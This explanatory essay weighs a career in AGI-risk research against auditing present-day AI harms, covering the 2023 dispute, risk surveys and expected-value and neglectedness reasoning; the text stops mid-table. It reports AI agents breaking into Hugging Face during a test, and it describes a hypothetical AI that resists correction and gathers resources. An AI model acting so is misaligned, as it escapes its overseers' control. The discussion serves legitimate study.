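# Choosing to work on AGI risk rather than present-day AI harms

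## What is being chosen, and how the dispute arose

People who want to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does can build careers on very different problems. Some study the future risk that AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), could cause a catastrophe. Others study the systems that companies and governments already use, and the people those systems harm. The two groups have disagreed publicly since 2023. Critics often accuse people who work on AGI risk of abandoning those whom AI already harms.

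Two invented people illustrate the choice. Hanna leaves a job at a payments company to research how to control future AI systems. She studies how a person could supervise a system whose work is too difficult for that person to check. Joseph audits the algorithm a welfare office uses to select claims for fraud investigation. He compares how often it wrongly flagged different groups of claimants in past decisions, and writes up the cases in which a family lost its payments because of a mistake. Hanna has the skills for Joseph's job. She has read his reports and thinks he is right, but she does nothing about the harms they describe. The question is whether that is a defensible way to spend a career.

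"Defensible" can mean three things, and people who argue about someone like Hanna often switch between them. The first is that her choice is permissible, meaning that it wrongs nobody. Her old job did nothing for welfare claimants either, and hardly anyone would have accused her of wronging them by holding it. The second is that the choice is reasonable given her beliefs. If she thinks there is a serious chance that AGI will kill a great many people in her lifetime, it makes sense for her to work on it. Even if she formed that belief carelessly, the fault lies in the belief and not in the career she based on it. The third, and most demanding, is that this is the best use of her career, which nobody can judge without knowing how many people already work on each problem, how much money they have and what she is good at.

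The answers can differ. Most careers are permissible but far from the best available. A reasonable choice can turn out badly because the belief behind it was false. The most useful job in the world might be impermissible for Hanna if she had promised a group of claimants to see their appeals through. So if Joseph shows that welfare audits are badly short of staff, he has said a lot about what would be best, but he has not yet shown that Hanna in particular owes it to anyone to fill the gap.

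"Neglect" is just as ambiguous. In the plainest sense, Hanna neglects welfare claimants because she does not work on their problem. In that sense Joseph neglects AGI risk, and both of them neglect malaria. A person can also neglect a problem by not caring about it. Hanna's choice of job is weak evidence of that, and how she votes, where she gives money and how she talks about claimants would be better evidence. A person can also neglect a problem by causing others to ignore it. If talk of AGI leads a legislator to drop a bill on automated welfare decisions, claimants lose something they would otherwise have had. Whether Hanna neglects claimants in this third sense depends on the effects of what she does rather than on how much she cares.

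### The vocabulary of the argument

AGI risk is the chance that AGI or still more capable systems cause a catastrophe, either because people lose control of them or because people misuse them. Existential risk covers only human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but from any cause, including nuclear war. If an AI disaster killed a million people and the world recovered, it would count towards AGI risk but not existential risk. Present-day harms are the injuries and injustices that deployed AI systems already cause, such as wrongful decisions of the kind Joseph finds, sexual deepfakes, and harm to vulnerable users.

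People often mention longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, alongside AGI risk. It is one reason to care about AGI risk, but not the only one. Hanna could fear AGI for the sake of people already alive and have no opinion about the far future.

Several other terms come from the economics of doing good. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous loss can count for more than a smaller loss that is certain. Marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or work does, rather than the average unit. The tenth auditor in Joseph's office may catch far fewer errors than the first did, even while the team's average stays high. Here, an area is underfunded when the next unit of resources would do more good there than where people now spend it, so a small budget alone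 is not enough to show that an area is underfunded.

Neglectedness means how few resources a problem receives relative to its size, and tractability means how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neither depends on how people feel about the problem, so one that everybody deplores can still be highly neglected. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. If an equally good researcher with nothing else useful to do would otherwise take Hanna's job, Hanna's contribution might be small even if the work matters a lot.

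### Two research communities

Hanna's field, AI safety, has historically centred on AGI risk, and Joseph's, AI ethics, on present-day harms, though there are exceptions in both. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the worry that an AI far more capable than people might pursue goals at odds with human survival. He thought the work of making such an AI safe had to be done before it was built, because the possible outcomes ranged from superb to catastrophic.

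In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues, gave engineers five problems to work on. A system may damage things its instructions don't cover, exploit a loophole in how its designers score it, do harm while trying things out, or fail when conditions differ from those of its training. The fifth problem, scalable oversight, is Hanna's subject: how people can supervise a system when they cannot check everything it does. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom came to rank existential risk very high.

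AI ethics grew out of other disciplines, including critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its best-known early audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face, and found that its accuracy differed by skin type and gender. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now called FAccT, which gave researchers like Joseph a venue of their own.

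The two communities explain failure differently. A safety researcher looking at the welfare algorithm will probably suspect that its objective was badly specified, so that it learned to find claims resembling past investigations instead of the suspicious claims the office asked for. A researcher from the ethics side is more likely to ask why the people in those past investigations were investigated, who chose the objective, and who can appeal. Both could be right about the same system, but they seldom write about it together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed inside one community.

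The boundary of AI safety is itself disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that Amodei and his colleagues had defined their subject as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Joseph's algorithm fits that description. Yet they argue that, in practice, safety researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal and reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to cover all harm from AI. That would be a tidier use of the term, but Hanna would still have to decide which harm to work on.

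### The quarrel of 2023

For some years the two communities mostly left each other alone. That changed in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also wanted watermarks on synthetic media, a system of audits, and liability for harm caused by AI, all of which would also help against present-day harms. Their first footnote listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* directly below *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language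 models.

The four answered the letter on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after she left Google. They agreed with the call for watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. "None" was too strong, since the signatories' first question was about machine-made propaganda and they had asked for liability. Still, the letter does not mention discrimination, or the workers who filter disturbing material out of AI systems for a living. The four's deeper complaint was that talk of "powerful digital minds" moves the blame from companies to machines. They argued that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

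Mitchell put it more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." "Ignoring" can mean any of the three senses of neglect, and much of the anger in the argument comes from not settling which one is meant. The charge in the DAIR reply also shifts within a few lines, from an ideology that overlooks actual harms to the danger of distracting everybody else. This second charge, the distraction claim, is that attention to AGI risk reduces the attention, money or law devoted to present-day harms. It needs evidence about legislators, funders and newspapers, not about the motives of the people who signed the letter.

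On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes the statement and adds that the harms people already feel must also be addressed, but the statement itself doesn't mention those harms.

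*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared the next day. It argued that global priorities must be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic and a war in Ukraine were already happening. It also argued that if the signatories really believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once. Since they had not, the paper reasoned, they presumably did not believe it.

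Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected other critics' replies that summer in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. The computer scientist Mark Riedl worried that research money and attention are limited, and that a focus on extinction implies other harms are of no consequence. Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference", meant to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI law. The journal *Nature* then published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

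Sætra and Danaher themselves found the split into two camps arbitrary, since any competent company plans both for a chemical spill next month and for the slow collapse of its business. They admitted that this argument would not persuade critics who see longtermism as a sinister ideology. Some people declined to pick a side. In August, the safety researchers Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for talking about present harms too. In October, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice issued a joint letter asking for American policies against both kinds of harm.

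### Why "long-term" no longer fits

In 2023 it seemed natural to call present-day AI harms short-term risks and AGI risk long-term. Sætra and Danaher used these terms in their paper's title, and in an illustrative chart they put runaway AI among the unlikely events. Many people who now work on AGI risk reject the label "long-term" because they expect AGI within years.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, gave one of the shortest timelines. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", and that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". On that schedule, the catastrophe might come before the welfare office has to renew its contract for Joseph's algorithm. Coxon also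 said that today's models pose no risk of extinction. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

In the same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a longer timeline. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he put the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10% over the next decade. Both men were forecasting disaster rather than AGI, which might arrive without causing one. Others decline to give a date at all. In a commentary written after that summer's events, Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, dismissed such percentages as guesswork and described self-improving AI as "still a research goal, and not an inevitability".

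The old label is misleading whatever the date turns out to be. The two causes still differ in their evidence. Joseph can name the families who lost their payments, while Hanna is working from a prediction, and would be even if the event were due next spring. Short forecasts do rule out the 2023 answer that AGI risk can wait. They also make the case for working on it easier to test and to undermine. If 2027 ends uneventfully, Coxon's version will look much weaker.

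Coxon made his forecast while resigning from Anthropic. In July 2026, during a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. On 8 September, Coxon announced that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Magazines soon returned to the 2023 dispute, with The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* on one side and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* on the other. Prospect quoted Emily Bender among other critics.

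## Whether the size of AGI risk justifies putting it first

People who work on AGI risk usually defend their choice by its scale. A wrongful benefits decision can ruin a family, but an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so they think even a modest chance of preventing one is worth a career. Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. If things go as badly as they could, the loss is enormous.
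2. The probability of that outcome is not negligible.
3. People can lower the probability by working on it.
4. Someone choosing between kinds of work should weigh each possible outcome by its probability as well as its size.

Together they imply that work on AGI risk has a high expected value, but not yet that Hanna should put it first. To conclude that, she also has to know what she could achieve elsewhere, for instance in Joseph's office, and compare the two.

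Hardly anyone disputes how great a loss human extinction would be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI could cause it. One is through accidents and misuse, such as someone using AI to design a lethal virus. The other, more prominent in the literature, is through an AI system that pursues its own goals. In this scenario, the designers cannot state exactly what they want, so the system ends up with a different goal. Almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because it needs both to get anything done, so it resists when people try to correct it. If it has meanwhile improved itself far beyond human ability, people cannot overcome that resistance.

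A sceptic can doubt any of these steps. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the step that requires making a virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares it to building with Lego without instructions, where a single misplaced piece ruins the whole model. If he is right, the catastrophe is less likely, but it would be just as large if it happened.

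### An example with round numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 10,000 people spend their careers on AGI risk, and that together they cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. Count only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive now:

0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000 expected lives

8,200,000 ÷ 10,000 = 820 expected lives per worker

The 820 is an average, and the last worker to join may add much less than the first. Hanna will also never be able to identify 820 people she saved. She has, in effect, a one in ten million chance of saving everyone from death, and 820 is that chance multiplied by the world's population.

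If the cut were a thousand times smaller, the 10,000 workers would save 8,200 expected lives, or about 0.8 each over a whole career. A surgeon can hope to save more than that, and so can a road engineer who gets a dangerous junction rebuilt. Joseph may save no lives, but if he restores the payments of several hundred families, he could easily do more good than saving 0.8 of a life would.

So the conclusion depends on how much the work lowers the risk. Demographers know the world's population to within a few per cent, but researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has measured how much safety work reduces it. That last figure is a guess, and lowering it a thousandfold would change Hanna's career from one of the best imaginable to a fairly ordinary one.

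There are no future generations in this sum, so the argument from scale does not need longtermism.

### What future generations add

Longtermism makes the number of lives at stake much larger. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future matter most in the most important choices people face today, because so many people could live then. Lowering the risk of extinction is one of their main examples.

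If humanity avoids extinction now and lasts another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion more people will live. In the example, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk would then be worth about 100 billion expected lives, or ten million per worker. Even the cut that was a thousand times smaller would be worth about 10,000 per worker instead of 0.8. Counting future generations therefore makes the argument work in the case where it had failed, since with stakes this large almost any reduction in risk looks worth a career.

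The calculation depends on two further assumptions. The first is the moral assumption that it is a loss if people never come to exist. Some philosophers deny this because nobody is there to suffer the loss. The second is that humanity will survive for a very long time if it escapes AI, which the philosopher David Thorstad challenges in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023).

Thorstad's argument is easiest to follow in symbols. Let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century and *v* the value of a century that humanity survives. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one, so getting through is worth *v*/*r*. Suppose safety work removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. The chance of getting through rises by *f* × *r*, and the gain is

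(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

A higher risk gives safety workers more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future they are protecting. These effects cancel out, so the size of the risk doesn't change the value of their work. Even if they removed all of this century's risk, the gain could not exceed the value of a single century.

If the risk stays at 10% per century, the original cut of 0.1 percentage points saves about 100 million lives in expectation rather than 100 billion. That is still about 10,000 per worker, but counting future people now raises the present-day figure only about twelvefold, and in the pessimistic case Hanna's figure falls back to roughly ten lives. To recover the astronomical figures, a longtermist has to argue that the risk is unusually high now and will then fall close to zero for a very long time. Some people expect this, for instance because they think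 a well-behaved AGI would protect humanity against everything else, but it is a large claim to add to an argument based on the size of the possible loss.

Thorstad's objection does no damage to the version that counts only people alive now. That version promised less in the first place.

### What researchers say the probability is

The most quoted survey is run by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled researchers who publish machine-learning papers since 2016. In 2023 it asked how likely AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. The middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

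AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business press report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

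A quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more, according to the commentator Richard Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Researchers who say 1% disagree a great deal with those who say 25%, but they agree that the risk is not negligible, which is all the second premise claims. Most people would not board a plane that had a 1% chance of crashing. Hanania is therefore too gloomy when he concludes from this spread that the field "can't agree on anything".

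The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 10% is not the chance that everyone dies. But in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". In 2023 AI Impacts also asked a vaguer question. It told respondents to assume that machines could outperform people at every task, and then to judge the chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Of those respondents, 38% gave a chance of at least 10%, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% figure.

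Other polls set the threshold far lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 18 of 24 AI risks as more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause financial losses that large.

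Estimates of the risk depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, while researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who attends such events, and partly to small changes in the question and the two years between the polls. Kauk notes that the estimates of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, differ from those of specialists by roughly a factor of ten.

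Smaller recent polls show the same disagreement. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of a catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, others thought a catastrophe unlikely, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more.

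AI Impacts' own sample could be skewed in either direction. Nine in ten of the people it contacted did not reply, and those worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer. But it probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues it drew on, and some of them are very worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These differences in period and conditions are easily lost. Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% for "the next decade", but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)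 gives it as "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than people's. He thinks the answers probably reflect published polls, so their agreement adds no evidence.

The table applies the worked example to the quartiles of the 2024 survey. It shows expected lives saved per worker, counting only people alive now, if 10,000 workers together remove a given share of the risk. The figures are illustrative, and they overstate the risk of extinction by treating the whole risk as extinction.

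| Share of the risk that the workers remove | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 820 | 2,050 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 | 82 | 205 |
| 0.001% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 2 |

The result is 25 times larger for the most worried quarter of researchers than for the least worried quarter, and a thousand times larger in the top row than in the bottom row. There is no survey data for choosing between the rows. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely the catastrophe is, but not how much of it safety research prevents.

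### If the probabilities are guesses

Many critics think the columns of that table are as worthless as the rows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can estimate a probability from the frequency of similar events, as a car insurer does, or derive it from a well-tested theory. They argue that extinction by AI has no similar events and no such theory, so any probability given for it is only a personal judgement expressed as a number.

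AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions much as Joseph does, makes the same argument. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to the "false precision" of polling experts about an unprecedented event and then multiplying their opinions as if they were measured frequencies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Scripps News, adds that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

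AI Impacts' own results are good evidence for this complaint. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. The two questions are close to equivalent, and Portfolio reports that the researchers do not fully understand the 56-year gap. Answers that change this much with the phrasing are not based on a stable estimate of probability. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable, also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

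The implications of this are less clear. Loi and colleagues write that expected utility theory ideally works with observed frequencies, but decision theorists have applied it to personal degrees of belief at least since Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Hanna also cannot avoid guessing the odds by refusing to state them, because if she goes to work for Joseph on the grounds that nobody knows them, she is acting as if they were low.

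The philosopher Huw Price gives the fullest reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which responds to the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about one in 100, though they had no large trials to go on either. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which was far closer to the engineers' rough estimate than to the official figure.

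Price suggests that a risk to the whole species should meet a safety standard at least as strict as the one for commercial flights, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. The researchers' median estimate of 10% would have to be a million times too high for the risk to meet that standard. An error that large is hard to believe, even after the episode with the two dates. Price also concludes that someone who wants to set the risk aside has a much heavier burden of proof than someone who wants to look into it.

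This is a strong answer to people who think AGI risk deserves no attention at all. It doesn't show that the risk is high (Price deliberately takes no side on that), that anyone can reduce it, or that it should come before other problems. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war meet the same low standard, and the principle gives no way to rank them. Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of AI risk, and he recommends a joined-up approach, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation. He does not use the principle to defend specialists like Hanna.

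Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, because their argument is about government policy. A state that restricts what companies may build has to justify itself to people who disagree, and the unease of several researchers is a poor justification. Hanna restricts nobody by changing jobs, so she may act on a hunch that no parliament should act on, provided she remembers that it is a hunch.

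AlgorithmWatch's second objection is to what Loi and colleagues call the "illusion of neutrality", a problem that better forecasts would not solve. A calculation that starts with extinction looks impartial because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, and deaths are easy to count. Dignity and justice are hard to count, so the people doing the calculation tend to give them too little weight, or none. They also suspect that forecasters favour short, tidy causal chains over slower political ones, such as rights violations that weaken democracy until governments can no longer deal with a crisis. They admit that this suspicion needs empirical research.

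Much of their criticism is directed at calculations that count practically infinite future generations, and it is fair there, because no present injustice can outweigh stakes that have no limit. The example with 8.2 billion people does have a limit, and Joseph can come out ahead in its bottom row. But the complaint about counting still applies. An audit that spares a family a false accusation of fraud does good that a count of expected lives leaves out, so Hanna's 820 and Joseph's zero don't show how much good each of them does.

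### Long shots

Suppose a stranger asks Hanna for her wallet and says that in return he will use secret powers to save a trillion lives. She is nearly sure he is lying. But however small a chance she gives his claim, he can name a number of lives so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Anyone who thinks she should keep her wallet must explain why the fourth premise, on which she should weigh outcomes by probability and size, does not oblige her to hand it over.

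Price grants that this is a reasonable worry in general but answers that it does not apply to AI, where the probabilities that experts claim are "very far from tiny". He is right about the probability of disaster, but the probability that Hanna prevents it is tiny, at one in ten million in the favourable version of the example and one in ten billion in the unfavourable one.

It is not absurd to act on a one-in-ten-million chance of making a difference. People vote in national elections at comparable odds of deciding the result, and airlines and regulators spend heavily to prevent serious accidents on commercial flights, which Price estimates occur at about that rate. If 10,000 people together have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing everyone's death, each person's average share is one in ten million. Few would call their project a Pascal's mugging, and it can't exist unless individuals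 join it.

A chance of one in ten billion is harder to defend in this way, and its value depends on whom Hanna counts. If she counts only living people, it is worth 0.8 of a life, so the job is simply not very valuable and there is no Pascal's mugging to worry about. Adding 100 trillion future people raises the value to about 10,000 lives, but nearly all the force of the argument then comes from multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number. Hanna has a stronger case if she leaves out the far future and accepts that her work must then have a real effect to be worth doing.

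### Whether the work lowers the risk

These calculations all assume that safety work helps, but it might do nothing or make matters worse. A method for controlling AI systems can also make them more useful, which may let a company sell them sooner and build the next generation sooner. Dario Amodei, who helped to write the 2016 agenda that defines Hanna's subject, now leads Anthropic, one of the companies racing to build these systems. According to International Business Times, Jacob Coxon said that people at Anthropic know very well what is at stake but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, people who understand the danger may still add to it.

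Even AI laboratory insiders who take the risk of extinction seriously disagree about which jobs reduce it. In September 2026 Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading laboratories, summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, calls that absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages viewers to be suspicious of her, since a laboratory pays her salary. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, so the interviews cannot show how common each view is.

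High stakes don't help with this problem, because they magnify mistakes as much as successes. Suppose the 10,000 workers have a 55% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. Each worker then saves 82 expected lives instead of 820. If the odds are even, the expected benefit is zero, and if they are reversed, each worker causes 82 expected deaths. A five-point drop in the chance that the work helps is therefore enough to eliminate the benefit, and nobody can estimate that chance to within five points.

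The best reply is that kinds of work differ, and Hanna can choose work where little is lost if it fails. An outside investigator who finds out how a group of AI agents escaped from a test provides information that is useful whatever people believe about extinction, and does not make the next model more capable. A different option comes from AlgorithmWatch's own argument. Loi and colleagues object that talk of AGI presents its arrival as inevitable when it should be a political choice. If societies can decide not to build AGI, persuading them not to is another way to lower the risk, though that needs campaigners and lawyers more than Hanna's research.

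Her own subject is harder to judge. She can plant errors in an AI system's work and count how many a human supervisor catches with her method. A good result would show that the method works on planted errors. She still wouldn't know how much the chance of extinction had fallen, or whether a company would take the result as permission to release a more powerful system.

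## How to tell whether an area is underfunded

Even if Hanna's research lowers the risk, she might do more good in Joseph's office. People who defend her choice often reply that hardly anyone works on AGI risk. A small budget or workforce is only a clue that more money or work would do more good in that area than elsewhere, since an area can also be small because its goal is impossible, as with perpetual motion.

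Showing that a field gets less funding than it deserves doesn't help much. *Everything is neglected*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls such claims trivially true of nearly every cause, since total charitable giving is limited. It recommends comparing a cause with the others a donor is choosing between. For Hanna, that means comparing her field with Joseph's, the other one she could work in.

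### Three ratios

The best-known method for making the comparison comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers. It splits the good that an extra unit of resources does into three ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
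- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources

When someone multiplies the three, "% of the problem solved" cancels, because it is below the line in the first ratio and above it in the second. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way. What remains is

good done ÷ extra unit of resources

which is the marginal value. The table works this out for two invented areas. Area A spends $100m a year and area B spends $20m, and the units of good are arbitrary.

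| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1m | 1% | 5% |
| Good done by an extra $1m | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Solving 1% of problem A does ten times as much good as solving 1% of problem B. But B is three times as tractable, and $1m would increase its budget by a much larger percentage, so the next $1m does more good in B.

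Neglectedness is usually the easiest of the three to estimate, because it only requires counting what people already spend. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest, because it requires a prediction. This may be why arguments about underfunding so often come back to budgets. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300bn for global health and under $100m for factory farming. An extra dollar is therefore a proportional increase over a thousand times larger for factory farming, but that doesn't show it would do more good there.

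### From a budget to a marginal value

When nobody knows how much an increase in resources would achieve, people often assume that every doubling does the same amount of good. If *R* is a field's resources and *a* is a weight that reflects how much the field matters, the benefit is then

*a* × ln(*R*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A doubling adds about 0.69 × *a*, whether the budget goes from $1m to $2m or from $1bn to $2bn. The marginal value is the slope of this curve:

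*a* ÷ *R*

The weight combines importance and tractability, and 1 ÷ *R* is neglectedness. In the table, a 1% increase does 0.1 units of good in A and 0.03 in B. Multiplying by 100 gives A a weight of 10 and B a weight of 3.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, explains why many fields might follow this curve. A field might have thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten cost $1m each to solve, ten cost $10m and ten cost $100m. If people start with the cheapest, the first ten cost $10m in total, the next ten $100m and the last ten $1bn. Each batch does as much good as the one before it, for ten times the money. The argument assumes that costs range this widely, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

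As evidence, Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. He admits that easy discoveries running out may not be the whole explanation. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) reports a study of American institutions that received between $3m and $440m a year from the National Institutes of Health. The better-funded ones produced fewer publications and less citation impact per dollar. However, publications are a poor measure of lives improved, and the study compared different institutions instead of testing what happened when one received more money.

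How quickly returns seem to diminish also depends on what people measure. A commenter on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, notes that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year as one did then. Research has become far more productive if people benefit from the number of transistors, but less productive if they benefit only from each doubling.

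### A worked example

With the shortcut, the two areas come out as before:

Area A: 10 ÷ 100 = 0.10 per $1m

Area B: 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 per $1m

So B is underfunded even though A matters more, but A should still have the larger budget. Each dollar moved from A to B lowers the marginal value of funding in B and raises it in A, and the total good is greatest when the two marginal values are equal. This happens when the budgets are in the same proportion as the weights, 10 to 3. The best split of the combined $120m is about $92m for A and $28m for B, which is $8m more than B has now.

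The next table shows what happens if one budget grows tenfold and the weights stay the same.

| | Budgets of A and B | Next $1m in A | Next $1m in B | Best split of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | $100m and $20m | 0.10 | 0.15 | $92m and $28m |
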